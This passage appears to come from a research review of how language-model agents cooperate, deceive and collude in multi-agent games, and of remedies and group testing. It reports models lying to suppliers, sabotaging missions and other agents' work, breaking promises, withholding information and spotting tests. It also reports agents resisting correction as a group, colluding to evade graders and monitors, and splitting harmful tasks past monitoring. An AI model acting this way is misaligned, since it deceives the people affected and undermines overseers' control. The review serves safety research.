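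Anthropic saw a similar problem when agents shared a system that could handle only a limited number of jobs. With no other way to coordinate, the agents wrote programs that requested a slot up to 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs. This might have given a single agent an advantage, but almost none got through when they all did it.

When similar agents know which round is last, they have an obvious moment to defect together. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models on a range of games, including ten-round social dilemmas in which the prompt stated the number of rounds. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54% of the time in each of the first nine rounds and never in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57% of the time in the last round, whereas people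 typically do so 10 to 20% of the time.

Affonso suggests that Opus 4.6 may value cooperation for its own sake, but acknowledges that the model may not apply backward induction. Its cooperation did fall from nearly 100% in the first round, but much of that drop could be retaliation, since some opponents defected. Opus 4.6 cooperated 93% of the time after an opponent cooperated and 4.5% of the time after an opponent defected. The models played only against fixed strategies, so the results can't show whether two copies of Gemini 3 Pro would keep cooperating until the last round or start defecting earlier.

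### Does deception help?

In social deduction games, some players have secret roles and can win only by misleading the rest. Models deceive in these games, as expected, so researchers can use them to study how models deceive and whether it works.

In Avalon, a team of good players tries to complete three missions out of five, while evil players hidden among them try to stop it. A single evil player on a mission can secretly make it fail. Ellawela (2026), in *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories*, ran 188 games among copies of GPT-5.1, most of which remembered earlier games. An evil player may let an early mission succeed to gain trust and sabotage a later one, even though this gives the good side one of the three successes it needs. Evil players did this in 9 of 12 five-player games when the model used medium or high reasoning effort, compared with 27 of 76 at low effort in the other experiments.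 Twelve games are too few to measure the difference precisely, but they suggest that longer reasoning makes this kind of temporary cooperation more common.

Reputation also affected whom the agents trusted. In a series of 50 games, the two players with the highest number of favourable descriptions after 20 games joined 46% more teams in the remaining 30 than the two with the lowest. Yet all five players were the same model, and the computer assigned their roles at random in every game. A good record was therefore little evidence of current loyalty, and one agent warned the others that relying on past games "can be a trap". An evil player could take advantage of a good record.

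In Among Us, hidden impostors try to eliminate the crew without being voted out. In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) ran 1,100 games with Llama 3.2, a model from 2024. The agents mostly deceived by being vague, and rarely told outright lies. They became more deceptive under suspicion, but this had no reliable connection with winning, which depended much more on the number of impostors. These results are weak evidence about current systems because a stronger model might lie more effectively.

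Fauchard, Carichon and colleagues (2026), in *Even More Deception*, changed the goal of one player in Werewolf, where six villagers try to identify two werewolves. They tested four models, with 30 games for each combination of model, role and goal. The villagers normally won about 71% of the time. When one villager's only goal was its own survival, their win rate fell by about 14 percentage points on average, though few of the individual comparisons were statistically significant. The Doctor, a villager who can protect one player each night, became much more likely to protect itself. With Qwen 3.5, it did so 38% of the time, up from 6%.

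These self-interested players showed no statistically clear increase in survival. Blumenkamp and Prorok's self-interested agent, by contrast, gained at its team's expense, perhaps because it had trained against that team, while the Werewolf players had only a new instruction. Fauchard and colleagues could easily tell from the players' private reasoning which goal each had, but the changes in goals barely showed in what the players said publicly.

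Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, studied promises in six one-shot games. They told each model what it and the other players had publicly announced, then asked what it would actually do. Nine models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of cases on average. Models broke promises 73% of the time when doing so could benefit them without harming the group, and 38% of the time when they could gain only at the group's expense.

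The researchers calculated these gains on the assumption that everyone else keeps their word. In one game, each player gets 1 if someone else volunteers, a volunteer gets 0, and everyone gets −5 if nobody volunteers. If two players have promised to volunteer, either can back out and gain a point without hurting anyone. But if both back out, everyone gets −5. Copies of the same model might well both back out, so a broken promise classed as harmless could in practice hurt the whole group.

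Deception also gained the informed agent little in *Four Bridges*. It ended up alone in a food room in 91% of games, with little difference between honest and deceptive play. Honesty often failed to help the other players. When the informed agent named the deadly room, at least one other player still entered it in 81% of games, compared with 95% when it did not. Among players who received a warning, 44% of those who openly doubted it entered the room, compared with 21% of those who did not. Honest warnings became believable in the version where everyone knew that one player was informed, because listeners had a reason to expect them. In that version, another player entered the deadly room in only 1 of 229 honest games.

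### Role-play, leading prompts and graders

Shkolnikov's main objection to such studies is that the model may only be playing a part. In one experiment, researchers asked GPT-4 to act as an investment manager under pressure and gave it an insider tip. It traded on the tip and hid the reason from its manager. Shkolnikov points out that the role and goal came from the prompt, and that changing the instructions greatly changed how often the model made the trade. The experiment therefore shows that GPT-4 can deceive, but not that it has deceptive aims of its own.

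Whether an agent is role-playing matters more for explaining its behaviour than for judging the harm, since a person deceived by a role-playing agent is still deceived. The role-playing objection is also weaker for Anthropic's coding experiment, where the agents had ordinary jobs and nobody asked them to play a competitive character.

Many other prompts do invite conflict. One prompt reproduced in *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026) calls the model a "competitive game player" and says that the lowest scorer will be shut down. The prompts in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* ask each model to maximise its own payout, and *Four Bridges* tells the informed agent that its knowledge is secret. *DecepEval* (2026) tests the effect of such pressures by giving nine models 1,532 tasks, each in a neutral version and a version with added pressure. The added pressure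 increased deception in all three families of tasks, even among models that rarely deceived in the neutral versions.

Prompts only partly explain deception. Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026), in *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, had agents declare whom they planned to attack in a game about shared resources. Some made false declarations even without permission to lie. Permission to lie mostly increased bluffs and diversions rather than direct betrayals. In the bidding games of *Evolving Deception* (2026), permission led GPT-5 to put more deception into its bids, but it didn't win more often.

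A prompt can also make agents look more cooperative than they are. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) uses a game in which a group must raise enough money to avoid a collective loss. Most models contributed about an equal share even when there was no risk of loss. They may have contributed a fair share by default, or they may have followed a hint in the prompt, since a group target and a fixed number of rounds suggest an obvious way to divide the cost.

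Graders are another source of error. Casey and colleagues count an agent as deceptive if it neither shares what the others need to know nor uses it to help them. Grok 4.6 met this definition mostly by staying silent or endorsing a plan that sent someone else to the death room, which it did in 69% of its games. If only false statements counted as deception, the original version of the game would contain hardly any, but Opus 5 would not count as deceptive either, even though it proposed the death room to another player in 90% of its games. Reporting each kind of behaviour separately is more informative than reporting a single rate.

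Three AI judges were unanimous on 346 of the 392 games in *Four Bridges*, and human annotators agreed with the final category 85% of the time on a sample of 24. This shows that the labels were fairly consistent, but not that the definition was right. Graders can also mistake a gamble for sabotage. If a player promises to volunteer and then backs out when nobody else has promised to, Shi and colleagues class this as sabotage, although they acknowledge that the player may have been hoping someone else would volunteer instead.

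### Are more capable models more cooperative?

In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, greater skill at finding the best response should make a selfish agent more likely to defect. *CoopEval* (2026) reports that recent models consistently defect in one-shot social dilemmas, with or without extended reasoning. But newer models reached truces much more often than older ones in the coding conflict, where an agent that understood why the others were interfering could see how to end it.

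In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) removed the incentive to defect. Ten copies of a model each held information that the others needed for their tasks. An agent lost nothing by sharing it, and each was instructed to maximise the group's total revenue. Across eight models, general ability was almost uncorrelated with the group's results. The researchers then automated either the requests for information or the responses, to separate unwillingness to help from lack of skill. The table gives the number of tasks completed as a share of what perfect play would achieve.

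| | Normal play | Requests automated | Sharing automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |

Yadav and colleagues conclude that o3 and o3-mini withheld information, and they found explicit reasoning about doing so in the private notes of weakly performing models. The evidence is stronger for o3, which shared truthfully at only 60% of the rate requested in normal play. O3-mini shared at 95% of that rate, but its results became much worse when the system made requests automatically. It may have been unable to handle so many requests at once, rather than unwilling to help.

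Trends across model generations also differ between companies. In Affonso's tests, cooperation among OpenAI's small models fell from 50% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8% for Gemini 2.0 to 57% for Gemini 3. Both companies' models became more capable over this period, so capability alone can't explain the changes. In *Four Bridges*, the more capable Claude and GPT models were no less deceptive than the smaller ones in the same families.

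A model's cooperation also depends on its partner. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026), models with at least 32 billion parameters always cooperated with copies of themselves and with one another in the prisoner's dilemma when they answered without step-by-step reasoning. The same models ended up in mutual defection when paired with an 8-billion-parameter model that tended to defect.

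## Risks for AI safety and possible remedies

How often agents cooperate is a poor measure of safety, because their cooperation can help or harm everyone else. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) classifies group failures by the agents' goals and by whether people want the agents to cooperate.

| Failure | Agents' goals | What people want | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
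| Miscoordination | The same | Cooperation | Drivers follow different rules for letting an ambulance pass |
| Conflict | Partly opposed | Cooperation | Fishing crews empty a shared lake |
| Collusion | Usually partly opposed | Competition | Sellers keep prices high |

To demonstrate miscoordination, Hammond and colleagues trained one GPT-3.5 model on American driving rules, under which drivers pull right for emergency vehicles, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull left. The two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. As an example of conflict, they cite a test in which groups of language models shared a fishery, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Even the best models used up the resource in nearly half of all cases.

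More capable agents should be better at avoiding miscoordination, because they can communicate and predict one another's moves. But greater capability could make conflict and collusion worse, since in those cases the agents' own goals are contrary to the result people want.

Manipulation doesn't fit neatly into any of the three categories of failure. The report counts an outcome as conflict if some agent could do better without making another worse off. Mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma qualifies, but one player exploiting the other by 5 points to 0 does not, because every alternative would leave the exploiter worse off. Hammond and colleagues instead treat deception and security weaknesses as risk factors that can lead to any of the three failures.

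### When manipulation pays under a correct reward

An agent can bluff even when its reward matches what its designer wants. Brown and Sandholm wanted Libratus to win money at poker, and bluffing was part of the best way to do that, so a more precise reward would not have removed the bluffs. In many other stories of AI misbehaviour, the designer rewards something slightly different from what they want, and the agent exploits the difference.

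A reward is arguably correct only if it covers everything people care about, which outside poker usually includes honesty, but the people who choose the reward may not be the ones harmed by what it leaves out. A company that trains a sales agent to maximise profit may get the profit it wanted while the agent misleads customers. Hammond and colleagues give the milder example of an assistant that books a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later, which leaves fewer tables for other diners. Aligning each agent with its own user therefore doesn't prevent conflict between users.

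Training favours manipulation only if agents compete for something and can influence their competitors. Blumenkamp and Prorok's self-interested agent did no harm with its messages when it wasn't competing with its team. The case for expecting manipulation is therefore much stronger in markets and negotiations than in teams with a single shared goal.

### What tests of single agents miss

Developers mostly test models one at a time. In an August 2026 analysis for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson reports that, apart from some basic tests of Claude Opus 5, Vending-Bench Arena is the only multi-agent evaluation in developers' system cards.

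A group of agents can lack a safety property that every member has. Anderson cites Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, who show that agents that each accept correction from people can still resist it as a group. He also cites Makins and colleagues, who show that monitoring each agent separately fails when someone splits a harmful task into harmless-looking pieces.

Agents may also fail together. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of situations. If ten agents failed independently, the chance of all ten failing at once would be 1 in 10²⁰. If they are copies of the same model reacting to the same file, the chance could be as high as 1 in 100. A monitor built on that model might fail too, so Anderson recommends using a different model for the monitor, ideally from another family.

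In incidents reported in 2026, agents from more than one developer coordinated in tests where they were supposed to work independently. But groups are not always more capable than individuals. Anderson notes an Anthropic result in which groups of agents found about as many software vulnerabilities as single agents that processed the same amount of text. He also accepts that a single-agent test could in theory reveal the same bad behaviour, but not how it would spread through a group.

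### Cooperation that harms outsiders

In the two-seller market that Calvano and colleagues studied, joint pricing costs buyers more than it earns the sellers. A benchmark that scored only the sellers would count joint pricing as better cooperation. There is some evidence of the same problem in real markets. Hammond and colleagues report that when German petrol stations adopted pricing algorithms, profit margins rose by 28% in markets with two competitors.

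Collusion could also undermine AI safety methods that depend on two models not cooperating, such as having one model look for mistakes in another's work or training a model by having a second one attack it. In Zeng and Rudzicz's card game, models with a secret channel to an ally challenged far fewer claims, and a checker that became this lenient would miss many errors. But the allies in that game both gained from challenging each other less, and a checking model may have no such incentive. Even without collusion, two copies of the same model could miss the same kinds of errors, which would weaken the check.

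Cooperation can still be better than conflict, as when Claude agents with incompatible instructions reached truces and stopped sabotaging one another's work. The effect on everyone involved, including people who aren't players, is a better measure than the rate of cooperation.

### How training regimes create different hazards

Developers increasingly train agents to work in groups, and Anderson argues that each way of training them has its own hazards. In fully cooperative training, agents carry out tasks for a coordinating agent. This may teach them to defer to a group even when the group is doing something wrong, and OpenAI believes that such training made its agents more deferential. If messages have to be short, agents may also develop a shorthand that people can't easily monitor.

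Developers create other hazards when they reward each agent for its share of a joint result. Suppose three agents split a fixed reward of 10 in proportion to their contributions, which are 4, 4 and 2. If the third agent secretly ruins half of another agent's work, the group's output falls from 10 to 8, but the third agent's reward rises from 2 to 2.5. Anderson expects such schemes to encourage free-riding, false claims of credit and efforts to hide useful work from other agents.

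Competitive training may produce exploitative strategies and attempts to gain power over other agents. Even training meant only to help agents resist exploitation could teach them to exploit others. The main evidence for this is the dishonesty of Claude Opus 4.7, but Anthropic trained that model in business skills as well as in resisting hostile agents, so it's unclear from its behaviour which kind of training was responsible. According to Andon Labs, the later Claude Fable 5 again lied to a supplier about a competing quote and planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies, but the cause can't be identified from that behaviour alone either.

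In principle, agents can resist exploitation without exploiting anyone. Tit-for-tat punishes defection but never earns more than its opponent over a whole match. In Vending-Bench Arena, GPT-5.5 made more money than Opus 4.7 while quoting real prices to suppliers and refunding all its customers, although it joined price cartels.

Defence and extortion require overlapping skills, such as predicting how a rival will react to a threat. Anderson adds that training agents to withstand pressure from other agents may tie them more closely to their current goal, which could make them harder for people to correct.

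### Cooperation that lasts only while it pays

An agent that cooperates only to avoid punishment behaves the same as one that would cooperate anyway, as long as punishment remains likely. With the standard prisoner's dilemma payoffs and a 90% chance of another round, defecting against a grim-trigger partner gains 2 points now and loses an expected 18 later. A selfish agent would therefore cooperate in every ordinary round. If one unusual round offered a gain of 20, it would defect, and observers could not have predicted this from its record of cooperation.

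TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 broke truces in the vending simulation, but cautions that this doesn't prove the model would do the same in a live business. Good behaviour in a simulation is also limited evidence, especially if the model knows it is being tested. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 easily told its fully simulated test sessions apart from records of real use. The UK AI Security Institute found that the model could distinguish real records from synthetic versions of the same tasks with 79% accuracy. Anthropic is somewhat reassured by an experiment in which suppressing the model's internal signs of recognising a test changed its behaviour only modestly.

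Cooperation that depends on incentives can still be useful, as in much trade between strangers, and it can last as long as the incentives do. Self-interest also doesn't easily explain some cases. Some Mythos 5 agents let rivals back in after locking them out, and Claude Opus 4.6 often cooperated even in the final round.

### The sceptical case

Most of the evidence comes from small games. Hammond and colleagues wrote in 2025 that methods for shaping opponents had not yet carried over to language models. Researchers have since applied them to a small model, but mostly in games with two possible moves. Any doubt about whether results from small games apply to advanced systems extends to both the risk that those systems will manipulate one another and the hope that reciprocity or contracts will stop them.

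Another problem is that researchers often report the most striking examples. Dharna and colleagues conclude from 26 anecdotes that unexpected behaviour is commonplace in modern AI. They mostly left out staged tests designed to provoke manipulation, so their examples are less artificial. But they chose the anecdotes for being surprising, and readers can't tell how many uneventful experiments there were for each one. Counting can give a different impression. Cicero's betrayals attracted attention, for example, but it seems to have broken promises less often than people did.

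Words such as "collude" and "betray" can make simple optimisation sound like plotting. Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that it may be hard to attribute intent to basic trading algorithms. Buyers pay the same high price whether or not the algorithms intend to collude, but intent matters when choosing a remedy. An agent that feints out of habit may stop after training against opponents that ignore feints, whereas one that plans to mislead its opponents may look for another way to do it.

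Finally, companies are self-interested too, and laws, contracts and reputations often restrain them. AI agents will sometimes operate under the same institutions, and some rules, such as US legislation on nuclear decisions, already require human control. These restraints are a good reason to doubt that conflicts in unregulated games will carry over unchanged to the real economy. But Hammond and colleagues note that the law on AI agents' contractual obligations and liability for harm is still underdeveloped. Institutions built to hold people responsible may also work poorly when agents act with little human oversight.

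### Comparing the remedies

Hammond and colleagues warn that a remedy is unlikely to work if it requires independent, self-interested developers to use the same learning algorithm or change their agents' goals.

| Remedy | What it changes | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Changed rewards | Which behaviour training strengthens | Each developer |
| Varied training partners | Which opponents an agent has learned to handle | Each developer |
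| Enforceable commitments | The payoff from breaking a promise | The parties and an enforcer |
| Reputation | The future cost of defecting | Whoever keeps the records |
| Mediators | Which agreements the parties can reach | The parties and the mediator |
| Group tests | What developers know before release | Developers or outside testers |

**Changed rewards.** Developers can penalise manipulation, but this may teach agents to hide it. Suppose a lie gains an agent 1 point, a grader catches it 10% of the time, and the penalty is 15 points. The agent then loses 0.5 points per lie on average. If the grader catches a subtler lie only 2% of the time, the agent still gains 0.7 points on average, so training will favour the subtler lie. Anderson warns that adding a language-model grader creates this kind of pressure to hide manipulation, and that agents might collude to evade the grader.

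Removing the incentive to lie avoids this problem. Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that it had renewed its efforts to fix or remove training environments that reward misaligned behaviour, but that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance. Removing training environments can also remove useful skills, as Opus 4.8's losses to fraudulent suppliers suggest. Another option is to reward agents for caring about others. Hammond and colleagues report that an aversion to unequal rewards improved cooperation in social dilemmas, but agents that care about others may be easier to exploit. Duque and colleagues trained agents to maximise joint reward, and these agents kept cooperating with a player that took advantage of them.

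**Varied training partners.** Training with a mixed pool of partners helped agents learn to cooperate in Weis and colleagues' experiments. There is also indirect evidence from an Anthropic experiment with language models, which varied the surroundings rather than the partners. Adding tools and more varied instructions to safety training substantially reduced misbehaviour by agents, even though the tools were no use for the tasks. However, agents may learn to extort if their training partners are easy to exploit, and no training pool can include every future opponent. Go programs that had trained against many attacks still lost to new ones.

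**Enforceable commitments.** Hughes and colleagues' chip-trading game showed that binding contracts work even between selfish agents. But an agent that can bind itself to keep a promise may also be able to bind itself to carry out a threat. In the version of chicken where each player loses 100 points in a crash, an agent could commit to going straight, so that its opponent must swerve or crash. If both commit, they crash. Commitments can also protect an agent, for example if it commits never to give in to threats. Hammond and colleagues suggest keeping people involved and limiting which commitments agents can make. Some agreements may also have to be unenforceable, because a binding contract would strengthen a price cartel.

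**Reputation.** Cooperation spread in Son and colleagues' experiments when agents could see one another's histories and choose their partners. But a record of past moves helps only if it stays attached to the right agent. Software is easy to copy, so a defector might return under a new name unless someone controls identities. A good record can also mislead, as it did in Avalon, where the computer assigned new roles in every game. Cartels can also use reputations to identify members that cut their prices.

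An AI mediator could search more possible agreements than people can and monitor whether the parties keep the one they make. However, the mediator may have interests of its own. *Adversarial Attacks in Cooperative AI* (Fujimoto and Pedersen, 2021) describes a hypothetical mediator that sells something whose value rises while negotiations are stalled. It could quietly increase disagreement in a way it could deny. Even if the mediator is honest, an agreement between the parties may hurt people outside the negotiation.

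### Attacks on cooperative agents

Fujimoto and Pedersen argue that methods for improving cooperation create new weaknesses. For example, agents may cooperate better if they keep explicit estimates of one another's private information, but an attacker can then tamper with those estimates.

They tested this in a trading game. Each of two players privately receives one of 12 items, and each sends one of 12 signals. Both then choose from 144 possible trades, and they score a point each only if both request the trade that exchanges their actual items. During training, an attacker changed the agents' beliefs b according to

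$$b' = b + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_b L),$$

where L measures the network's error and ε sets the size of the change. This shifts every number in the direction that increases the error. Groups that trained normally reached the best policy almost every time within 1,000 episodes. Groups under attack did so much less often, and larger changes generally did more damage.

The attacker needed access to the agents' networks and beliefs during training, which an outsider would rarely have. The changes were also large, with ε set to 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 for beliefs that range from 0 to 1. The experiment shows that tampering with beliefs can prevent cooperation, but not that it would be easy to do or hard to notice.

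Fujimoto and Pedersen also propose an attack on large groups whose members respond to an average of everyone's observations. If an attacker shifts the observations of n out of N agents by δ, the average moves by nδ/N. For example, shifting the observations of 300 out of 1,000 agents by 0.1 moves the average by 0.03. Each change might be too small to trigger an alarm, but together they would affect every agent that uses the average. Fujimoto and Pedersen did not test this attack in an experiment.

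An outsider can disrupt reciprocity if it can make one player's cooperation look like defection. A single false signal does as much damage as an accidental defection, and between two grim-trigger players it ends cooperation permanently. More forgiving agents would be harder to disrupt this way but easier to exploit with real defections.

### Testing agents in groups

Tests with several agents can expose problems that single-agent tests cannot. Useful tests would vary the chance of another round, the size of the gain from defecting, and whether the agents know when the game will end. They would also include partners that never retaliate, to see whether agents exploit them, and attackers that try to disrupt cooperation. The results should also count losses to outsiders.

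The number of combinations to test grows quickly. Five models can form 70 different groups of four if a group can contain several copies of the same model. Testing each group at three time horizons and three levels of stakes requires 630 conditions, or 31,500 games at 50 games per condition. Agents may also recognise the tests, and developers that train on the results may teach them to pass without changing how they behave elsewhere. Anthropic says identifying the most concerning behaviour before release remains difficult. Hammond and colleagues therefore call for studies of how well such tests match real deployments.

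Testers can save effort by concentrating on conditions where theory predicts a change in behavior. Against a grim-trigger partner, a selfish agent should cooperate when the chance of another round is 0.6 but defect when it is 0.4. An agent that cooperates only at 0.6 is probably responding to the incentive. One that cooperates at both may have a more stable tendency to cooperate, or it may not have worked out that defecting has a higher payoff at 0.4. Asking it in a separate session to calculate each strategy's payoff would help distinguish these explanations.
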